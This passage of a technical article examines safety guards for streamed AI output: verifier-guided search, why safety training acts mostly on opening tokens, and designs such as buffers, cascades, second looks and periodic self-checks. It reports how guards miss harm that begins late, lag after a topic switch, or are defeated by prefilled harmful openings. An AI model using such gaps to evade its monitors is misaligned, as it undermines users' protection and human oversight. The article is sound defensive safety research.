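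They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With a single solution, search was clearly ahead of repeated sampling. On grade-school problems, search with a process reward model started over 20 points ahead, but it had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH set, search with a value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Search did worse at these larger counts even though it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling.

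The next table gives search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model. In the last column, neither the model nor the verifier had trained on problems from the hardest level.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
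| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues traced the failures by finishing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches with a value model, the program had generated a promising partial solution at every step, but at some step the verifier ranked all the promising ones too low to be kept. Repeated sampling can't fail this way because it never discards partial solutions.

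Reducing the verifier's influence helped. When the program chose candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, it kept a promising one up to 11.8 percentage points more often. Another method completed each partial solution once and used the same verifier to score the result. Using that score alone worked better than combining it with the verifier's forecast from the partial solution. The score was therefore more useful than the forecast, even though a single completion is a very noisy guide.

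These results only partly apply to safety. Coverage counts a success if any of 32 solutions is right, but a chat service shows the user one answer, and with one answer the search did better at every level of difficulty. A more relevant finding is that when Yu and colleagues kept eight solutions in development and generated more candidates for each, coverage didn't improve and sometimes fell, as in the invented example with 64 openings. They didn't test larger verifiers, and they trained their process reward model on noisy labels, so better verifiers may allow more selection before it stops helping. The 2026 work on overestimation gives a reason to expect that there will still be such a limit while the scores contain errors.

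### What training on a score changes

Selection leaves the model as it was. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the model's parameters so that it writes answers with better scores. In the usual form the score belongs to the finished answer, and the objective also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour:

λ E[Harm] + KL(new model ‖ original model).

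KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The number λ sets how much the training cares about harm.

Young worked out how each token position contributes to this training. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises expected harm fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Young's theorem is

gradient of E[Harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | prefix))],

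where hₜ is again the expected harm after token *t*, and ∇ log P shows how the parameters affect the probability of that token. The covariance is large if the tokens that a parameter makes more likely are also the ones that raise expected harm. The proof relies on the forecast being a martingale:

1. The harm of an answer is the starting forecast plus a change at every token.
2. Changes before token *t* are already fixed when the model chooses that token, so they don't affect which choice is better.
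3. Changes after token *t* average to zero, whichever token the model chooses.
4. Only the change at token *t* remains, and its covariance with ∇ log P gives the formula.

When the hotel's model chooses between "Call" and something else, the formula shows that expected harm rises with the log-odds of "Call" at the rate 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.41 − 0.01) = 0.036, so training makes "Call" less likely. Suppose instead that the resident's number is already on the screen and the judge gives the answer a 1 whatever follows. The model can apologise or add the home address. Both choices lead to a harm of 1, so the difference is zero and training doesn't favour apologising over adding the address.

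Young proves that positions after harm is settled contribute nothing to the gradient. Young also proves that when harm is almost settled, the squared size of a position's contribution is at most a constant times its harm information Iₜ. If one token has a hundredth of another's harm information, the upper limit on its contribution can therefore be one-tenth as large.

The theorem applies exactly if a company trains a model on a partial score, such as one from a judge that reads only the first 50 tokens. Those tokens then fully determine the scored harm, so later tokens get no training signal from the score. Later text can still change, because the same parameters produce every token, but Young shows that these changes are uncorrelated with the scored harm.

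### Why safety training concentrates on the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues had already observed the pattern that Young set out to explain. They compared how safety-trained and original versions of Llama 2 and Gemma predicted the tokens of harmful answers to 330 requests. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its own answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

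The researchers also started answers from the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a few opening words could provide most of the safety gain. When they gave the safety-trained models more and more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50%.

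Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than Young's. People who write training examples don't naturally write answers that start harmfully and then refuse. RLHF scores the model on its own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, training can correct what follows a harmful opening in only that one answer, even if the judge would reward a recovery.

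*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a third account, which covers training on fixed examples of refusals or on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. Training changes a probability very little when it is already close to 1, so most of the change goes to the first words. For example, after "I cannot fulfill your", the original model already expects "request". Their proof assumes the model is almost certain of each later token. The probabilities they measured rose after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where their mathematical bound rules out nothing. They describe the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption.

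These explanations are compatible, and Qi and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish between them. Young's explanation depends heavily on how the judge scores answers. If a judge gives a harm score of 0.9 to full instructions but 0.4 to an answer that the model breaks off halfway, the opening doesn't determine the harm, and the later tokens get a training signal. Young's stronger conclusion, that standard training can't produce safety deep into an answer however well it is done, holds only when the score gives no credit for breaking off a harmful answer.

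A model does not necessarily behave badly at positions that receive no training signal. Young notes that the original model may already be safe or harmful at later positions. The weak recovery that Qi and colleagues saw also depends on the original model's tendency to continue whatever it has started, the same tendency that made the untrained Llama 2 keep refusing. In newer models, whether a response is harmful may also be determined later, as it was for GPT-OSS-20B in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, so more positions would receive a signal.

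If a missing signal is part of the cause, adding that signal should help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it often became more robust against common attacks. Young gives a theoretical version that penalises the model for assigning a low probability to words such as "Sorry" after harmful prefixes. Once the text so far has determined the harm, the model's best response to a penalty of weight 3 is to add 3 to the log-odds of such a word. This raises a probability of 1% to about 17%, but raises one in a million to only about 20 in a million, so the method works poorly where the original model almost never switches to a refusal.

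None of this explains why harm would begin late. In the hotel example, whether the answer discloses the number is undecided until the fifth sentence, so training that scored many complete answers of this kind would affect the choice between "Call" and something safer, 80 tokens in. Young's theorem concerns the lack of an apology after the number has appeared. By then the guest has the number, so a guard that relied on the model to correct itself would be too late.

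## When should a guard wait, or look further, before deciding?

In quiescence search, a chess program plays out captures before it scores a position. Similarly, a service that streams text can wait for the model to write more, or use more computation on the text it already has, for example by giving it to a stronger guard. Waiting lets the guard judge the real continuation, which a chess program can't do because its opponent hasn't moved yet. But waiting delays the text if the service holds it back, and otherwise risks showing the user unsafe text before the guard has judged it.

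### Waiting for another high score

The simplest remedy is to ignore a single high score. Qwen3Guard-Stream acts only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe. Lenin and colleagues adopted that rule for moderately high scores in HaloGuard 2.0, but also let the guard act on a single token that scores above 0.975.

Suppose a guard gives one harmless token in a thousand a high score by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. In a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens, a rule that stops at the first high score will wrongly stop the answer 63% of the time. A rule that needs two high scores in a row will do so about 0.1% of the time. Real scores aren't independent, because whatever causes a mistake at one token is usually still present at the next. If one mistake in five is followed by another, the first rule wrongly stops the answer about 55% of the time and the second about 15%, so waiting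 for a second high score still causes false stops much less often, in exchange for one extra token of exposure.

Requiring a longer run of high scores would remove more false stops, but a rule that needs ten in a row can't stop a harmful answer of five tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that such rules, and rules that average the scores over a window, do well on test sets where most harmful answers are long, so the problem doesn't show up in the overall F1. They therefore considered only rules that could fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens. However, their own multilingual guard doesn't meet this standard, because it needs three scores in a row of at least 0.675 and so can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

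The English guard's two thresholds came from trying many values on the test sets, which could have inflated its results. Thresholds chosen on one half of each set and tested on the other gave a mean F1 of 83.3 instead of 83.6, so the effect was small.

A stopping rule adds no information about the text. It helps when a high score is a temporary error, but not when the guard consistently misclassifies the answer or the decisive sentence hasn't been generated yet. The two versions of the hotel's answer have the same scores up to token 80, so no rule applied to those scores can tell them apart.

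### Judging at the end of a sentence

A guard can also wait for a natural place to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that gives a verdict only when a sentence ends. The service hides each sentence until the guard has passed it, and the model writes the next one in the meantime.

This guard gives six verdicts on the hotel's answer instead of 120. The fifth comes at token 100, when the disclosure is complete and before the guest has read any of it. A buffer of fixed size can split such a sentence, as the 50-token chunks did when the disclosure began ten tokens later. Fewer verdicts also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, and a text that ends at a full stop is more like the finished texts that developers usually train guards on.

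Yu and colleagues built a training set of 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, they took more of the partial texts from around the first unsafe sentence, so that the guard would learn where harm begins. On one public test set, a version trained only on full answers flagged 54% of the harmful answers by the end of the first sentence, while a version also trained on the partial texts flagged 83%.

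Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70% and 9.3%. SentGuard's false positive rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the sets. But the two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, not from the onset of harm, so the result shows that SentGuard reacts early but not that it reacts at the right moment. A guard that flagged the hotel's answer after the parade and the food stalls would get full credit, while one that waited for the disclosure would count as slow.

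The delay depends on whether the model keeps writing during each check. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model stops for every check, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing at up to 160 tokens a second, it takes at least 62 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready and only the last one adds to the finishing time. At 320 tokens a second, the guard can't quite keep up, and the added time rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

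These figures leave out the wait for the first sentence. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write, and the user sees nothing until the guard has passed it. The wait can be longer for text without sentence ends, such as a table or a long piece of code. Yu and colleagues place each verdict at a sentence end or at the end of the answer, so a service that followed their definition strictly would hold such text back until the model had finished.

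Sentence ends aren't always settled positions either. If one sentence names the resident and the next gives "her number", the guard can pass the first, and the guest will then have half of the disclosure. The guard can still stop the number, because it judges the second sentence together with the first.

### Holding back the last forty tokens

A rolling buffer doesn't depend on punctuation. The service always keeps the newest *B* tokens hidden, and releases a token only when *B* more have followed it and the guard hasn't fired. If the model writes *v* tokens a second, and the guard fires when *d* harmful tokens exist, then

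delay = *B* / *v*, and exposure = max(0, *d* − *B*).

At 50 tokens a second, holding back 40 tokens delays the output by 0.8 seconds and keeps the user from seeing any harm that the guard detects within 40 tokens of its onset. In the hotel's answer, HaloGuard 2.0's rule fired at the sixth harmful token, so holding back even ten tokens would have been enough to hide the harm.

| Tokens held back | Delay before the first word | Exposure if the guard fires at the 6th harmful token | At the 30th | At the 60th |
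|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.8 seconds | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 4 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user experiences this delay only once, before the first word appears. The text then arrives at its normal pace, and when the model finishes, the service can release the last 40 tokens together, so the complete answer arrives at about the same time as it would have without the buffer. An answer shorter than 40 tokens stays hidden until it is complete.

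A rolling buffer of 40 tokens protects better than separate chunks of 40. When the guard checks a chunk, it sees 39 tokens after the first one but none after the last. With a rolling buffer, it sees 40 later tokens before releasing each one, except near the end of the answer, where fewer remain. A buffer also keeps the start of a harmful passage off the screen until the guard has recognised it, which overlap between windows does not do.

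The guard's processing time uses up part of the buffer. HaloGuard 2.0 needs about 22 milliseconds per token on one processor, while a model writing 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds. If the guard handled the tokens strictly one at a time, it would be about ten tokens behind when it reached token 86. By the time it fired, the model would have written 16 harmful tokens instead of six, still well within a buffer of 40.

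Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer to operators who can't accept any leakage of the most severe kinds of harm. The buffer doesn't help with harm the guard never detects. Suppose a 40-token buffer hides all the harm that the guard catches, whether on time or late, in the invented test of 100 answers at each depth. Mean exposure falls from 10 tokens to about 2 for answers that are harmful from the start. For answers where harm begins after 1,000 tokens, it falls only from 23 to 16, because most of that exposure comes from undetected harm.

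A buffer can reduce false stops indirectly, by letting the operator use a slower, steadier stopping rule. In the earlier example, smoothing the scores over 16 tokens, as the linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does, delayed the stop until the ninth harmful token. With 40 tokens held back, none of those nine tokens reaches the user.

A fixed buffer is still more like a deeper chess search than like quiescence search, because it delays all answers equally, even ordinary ones. The remaining remedies apply the extra effort where something looks wrong, or at regular checkpoints.

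### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, add a second look that takes place only after an alarm. Their example is the phrase "how to overdose", which can trigger a streaming guard even in a text about preventing overdoses. The system works as follows:

1. A small streaming guard, based on Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters, judges every token.
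2. When it judges a token unsafe, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue.
3. This verifier then reasons in writing about the existing text together with the predicted continuation, and gives its own verdict.
4. The service blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The main model keeps writing in the meantime.

To train the verifier, Wang and colleagues cut answers at random points and had GPT-4o write the predictions and the reasoning. Another model compared each prediction with the actual continuation, and the researchers discarded examples with poor matches or with reasoning that led to the wrong verdict. The verifier makes its forecast in words and only when there is an alarm, whereas guards trained on rollouts give a numerical forecast at every token.

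They tested the system on answers by GPT-4o. False refusals are the share of harmless but sensitive requests that end in a refusal, and attack success is the share of disguised harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. They retrained the first guard as well as adding the second look, and the results let us separate the effects of the two changes.

| First guard | Second look | False refusals | Attack success |
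|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 28.37% | 17.18% |
| Retrained | No | 28.71% | 12.03% |
| Original | Yes | 7.11% | 17.10% |
| Retrained | Yes | 7.20% | 12.51% |

The second look removed about three-quarters of the false refusals and left attack success almost unchanged. With the retrained guard, attack success rose from 12.03% to 12.51%, and the whole increase came from one of the four attack sets. On answers by DeepSeek-R1, false refusals fell from 20.87% to 9.37% and attack success fell from 6.46% to 6.35%. The second look can only cancel stops, so it can't have lowered attack success, and differences of a tenth of a point are probably noise.

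Retraining produced the whole reduction in attack success. Wang and colleagues credit a method that takes the part of the reasoning data's gradient that lies along the ordinary safety gradient and adds it to that gradient. Unless the two gradients conflict strongly, this addition changes only the size of each training step, not its direction. The gain may therefore come mainly from the additional token labels, which a larger guard supplied.

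A verifier that checks only the answers a first guard flags can overturn those flags, but it can't catch harmful answers the guard missed. If the guard flags 90 of 100 harmful answers and the verifier confirms 98% of those, the system stops about 88. Even a perfect verifier would stop only 90, because it would never see the other 10. Quiescence search had the same weakness when it skipped the quiet pawn move that trapped the bishop, because only captures triggered a closer look.

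The second look also takes time. If it takes half a second and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the model adds another 25 tokens, which is more than the hotel's whole disclosure. Wang and colleagues measured how long the complete process takes, but not how much harmful text a user would read before the second verdict. A buffer that holds back 40 tokens would hide all 31 harmful tokens, six written before the alarm and 25 during the second look. A user whose answer passed the second look would not notice the alarm.

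### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger guard

In a cascade, a guard that needs little computation checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a guard that needs more. The obvious way to catch more harm with this second look is to make the first guard much more sensitive. Its false alarms use some extra computation but don't interrupt an answer, so its threshold can be far lower than if it stopped answers on its own.

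Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades for Claude. In the first, a classifier about a third as expensive as the main one reads every exchange. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The lightweight first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of this compute. Even if it sent nothing to the next stage, compute use couldn't fall below a third, so the next reduction had to come from the first stage.

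The later production version runs the linear probe first, which adds almost no compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier. For these exchanges, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Traffic passed on | Computation, relative to the older separate classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures per thousand attempts |
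|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads everything | Not applicable | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Small classifier first | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe first | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

Moving from one classifier to the first cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, though a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient main classifier. The failure rate hardly changed. The production version's lower rate is based on one failure in about 198,000 attempts. The first cascade's rate would predict 1.7 failures in that many attempts, so the production version may be no safer. The refusal rates are more informative. If the probe stopped answers on its own at the same threshold, it would interrupt 5.5% of Claude's traffic instead of 0.05%, because only about one in 110 exchanges it passes on ends in a refusal.

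*PGuard* describes the same arrangement, with a guard attached to the main model as the first stage and a reasoning guard as the second. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the attached guard increased total running time by 0.82% to 2.26%, so such a first stage is fast enough to run on every answer.

### Harmful frames in streamed video

Cunningham and colleagues counted successful attacks, not how much harmful text got out before a stop. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, from November 2026, measures the amount shown. Its video model produces a clip of about five seconds in seven chunks and shows each chunk as soon as it is ready. Let *N* be the number of chunks, ν the first harmful one, τ the one at which the guard stops the stream, and hₜ the number of harmful frames in chunk *t*. The exposure is

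E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_m, where m is the smaller of τ − 1 and *N*.

Suppose harm begins in chunk 3 and each chunk from then on has 12 harmful frames. If the guard stops the stream at chunk 5, the viewer sees chunks 3 and 4, or 24 harmful frames. If the guard never stops the stream, τ is *N* + 1 and the sum runs to the end. If the guard stops the stream at the onset or earlier, the sum is empty and exposure is zero. The same formula works for text, with harmful tokens in place of frames.

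The lightweight guard reads the video model's internal state before the chunk becomes a picture. If the guard's score passes a threshold, the service holds that chunk while a much larger model checks it and decides. The researchers varied which chunks the larger model read. They measured its workload as the number of frames it read in a harmless clip, and measured exposure in clips made from harmful requests.

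| Chunks given to the strong check | Frames read per harmless clip | Harmful frames shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.25 |
| Random chunks | 4.8 | 37.20 |
| The opening chunk | 9.0 | 13.40 |
| Chosen by the cheap guard | 5.3 | 2.35 |
| Chosen by the cheap guard at a lower threshold | 40.3 | 0.91 |
| Every chunk | 80.1 | 0.91 |

When the cheap guard chose which chunks to check, the strong check did nearly as well as when it ran on every chunk, with a fifteenth of the compute. Spending the same compute on random chunks achieved very little, so the benefit comes from the cheap guard's ranking. With half the compute needed to check every chunk, the cascade matched the strong check run on all of them. It can't do better than that, because it still lets through any harm that the cheap guard never flags or the strong check misses.

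The fourteen-fifteenths reduction applies only to harmless clips. Harmful clips trigger more checks, so the strong check's total running time per clip, averaged over both kinds, fell less, from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds. The method still suits an ordinary service, where nearly everything is harmless. A harmless clip waited an average of 0.14 seconds in total, because only flagged chunks had to wait.

The cascade also made fewer errors of both kinds than its lightweight guard alone. When the lightweight guard stopped clips by itself, viewers saw 6.61 harmful frames and 4.4% of harmless clips ended early. With the strong check behind it, those figures were 2.35 frames and 0.4%. The lower threshold catches more harm, and the strong check removes the extra false alarms.

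The strong check helped to define which frames counted as harmful, so every result that uses it looks better than it should. The researchers therefore had 50 people judge chunks, including every chunk of 70 clips. By those judgements, exposure was 48.6 frames with no defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with the strong check on every chunk. The cascade's advantage over random checking therefore does not depend on the original labels.

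Harm usually appears early, but a guard that reserves its strong check for openings can miss harm that begins later. Of the harmful answers that PGuard's versions with a running state detected, they flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. In the video study, however, a fixed schedule of checking openings left 3.16 harmful frames when violence began immediately and 32.34 when it began later. The cascade left 1.04 and 3.71, respectively.

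A cascade fails when its lightweight first guard misses a change. In another test, the request switched to something harmful partway through the clip. The cascade left 6.63 harmful frames, compared with 9.66 for random checks and 1.48 for the strong check on every chunk. The researchers attribute this to the model's stored state, which still reflected the harmless opening after the pictures had changed. A text guard that reads a model's activations could lag in the same way, so an operator should test the first stage separately, as well as the whole cascade, on answers that turn harmful late.

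Longer streams also need a larger budget. With 21 chunks instead of seven, the cascade left 8.78 harmful frames when the strong check read 6.7 frames per harmless clip, and 3.76 when it read 19.7.

### Should the guard add up its evidence?

A guard can stop on the current score alone, which the video researchers call a memoryless test, or it can let weak signs accumulate. The classical way to accumulate them is a cumulative sum,

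Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ),

where sₜ is the score of chunk *t*, positive when the chunk looks harmful and negative when it looks harmless. Suppose the scores are −2, 1, 1 and 1, and the threshold is 2.5. The sum goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and crosses it at the fourth chunk, although no single score comes close. The maximum with zero prevents a long harmless opening from building up credit that later harm would first have to use up.

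In theory, this rule has the smallest worst-case delay in detecting harm for a given rate of false alarms, provided the guard knows exactly how likely each score is before and after harm begins. In the cascade, however, the memoryless test did slightly better, leaving 2.35 harmful frames where this rule left 2.43. That difference is too small to mean much, but adding up the evidence clearly brought no benefit, because the threshold was so low that the first harmful chunk was usually enough to cross it.

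When the lightweight guard had to stop clips by itself and could interrupt only about 1% of harmless ones, the cumulative sum did much better, with 11.61 harmful frames against 18.82. The sum is designed to catch several moderately suspicious chunks in a row, which a guard with a high threshold misses. At a 5% limit, the difference disappeared again.

A chunk of video lasts about three-quarters of a second and contains far more evidence than one token, so combining scores probably helps a text guard that scores every token more than it helps a video guard. An operator with a strong second stage can combine only a few scores, because a false alarm does little harm. There is more reason to wait for several signs when the guard acts alone.

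### Having the model check itself again

Refusal training mainly affects the first words of an answer, so a model is poorly prepared to stop once it has started writing something harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) use the same training later in the answer. At regular points, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn to the copy. The model has learned to decide at this marker whether to refuse.

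One version of the method needs no training. The model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted marker. If they contain a refusal, the service stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and the original answer continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the model's activations at the marker, which takes a single pass through the model and generates no tokens.

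Zhang and colleagues tested whether models would stop once an answer already contained harmful text. After 500 tokens of harmful text, an unmodified Gemma 2 model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. A version trained on answers that turn into refusals partway through refused in 47–61% of cases. The probe stopped close to 100% of harmful answers on every model they tested, even after up to 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped answers to ordinary questions. The version that writes a continuation stopped more than 95% on most models with good safety training, but fewer on models with weaker training.

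Waiting made the probe's task easier. Just after the request, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped a great deal. They separated as the answer grew, but only at the inserted marker, not at the most recent ordinary token. This fits the idea that the marker prompts the model to sum up and judge what it has written.

These checks run on a schedule without needing an alarm, so they can find harm that another guard has missed. However, the harmful answers in the test came from a model trained to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers cut them off at different depths, leaving dozens to thousands of harmful tokens to judge at each check. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the checks catch one harmful sentence after a long harmless passage, where the model has much less harmful text to judge. A model is also a poor judge of kinds of harm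 that its training didn't cover.

With checks every 100 tokens and no buffer, a user can read up to 100 harmful tokens before the next check. In the hotel's answer, the check at token 100 would come just after the last private detail. Holding back 100 tokens would keep the user from seeing those details before the check, but would add a two-second delay. More frequent checks would allow a shorter buffer but take more computation. Having the model write 20 extra tokens every 100 tokens increases the total it writes by up to a fifth, whereas the probe adds only one short pass per check.

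### What each remedy costs

The figures in the table are based on 50 tokens a second and 20-token sentences, except those for the cascade, which come from the video study. Exposure here means harm that the guard detects after some of it has been written, and a miss is harm that it never detects.

| Remedy | Delay for the user | Extra computation | Error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two high scores in a row | None | None | False stops |
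| Verdicts at sentence ends | About 0.4 seconds before the first sentence | One check per sentence | Exposure, and some false stops |
| Buffer of 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds before the first word | None | Exposure |
| Second look after an alarm | None if the text keeps flowing | A written judgement for each alarm | False stops |
| Cascade | 0.14 seconds on average for a harmless clip | About a fifteenth of the strong check's work on harmless clips | Misses and false stops, compared with the cheap guard alone |
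| Model checks itself every 100 tokens | None, or 2 seconds with a buffer that covers the gap | Up to 20 tokens, or one short pass, per check | Misses |
| Whole answer held until checked | 2.4 seconds for 120 tokens, 24 seconds for 1,200 | One check | Exposure, and false stops caused by unfinished text |
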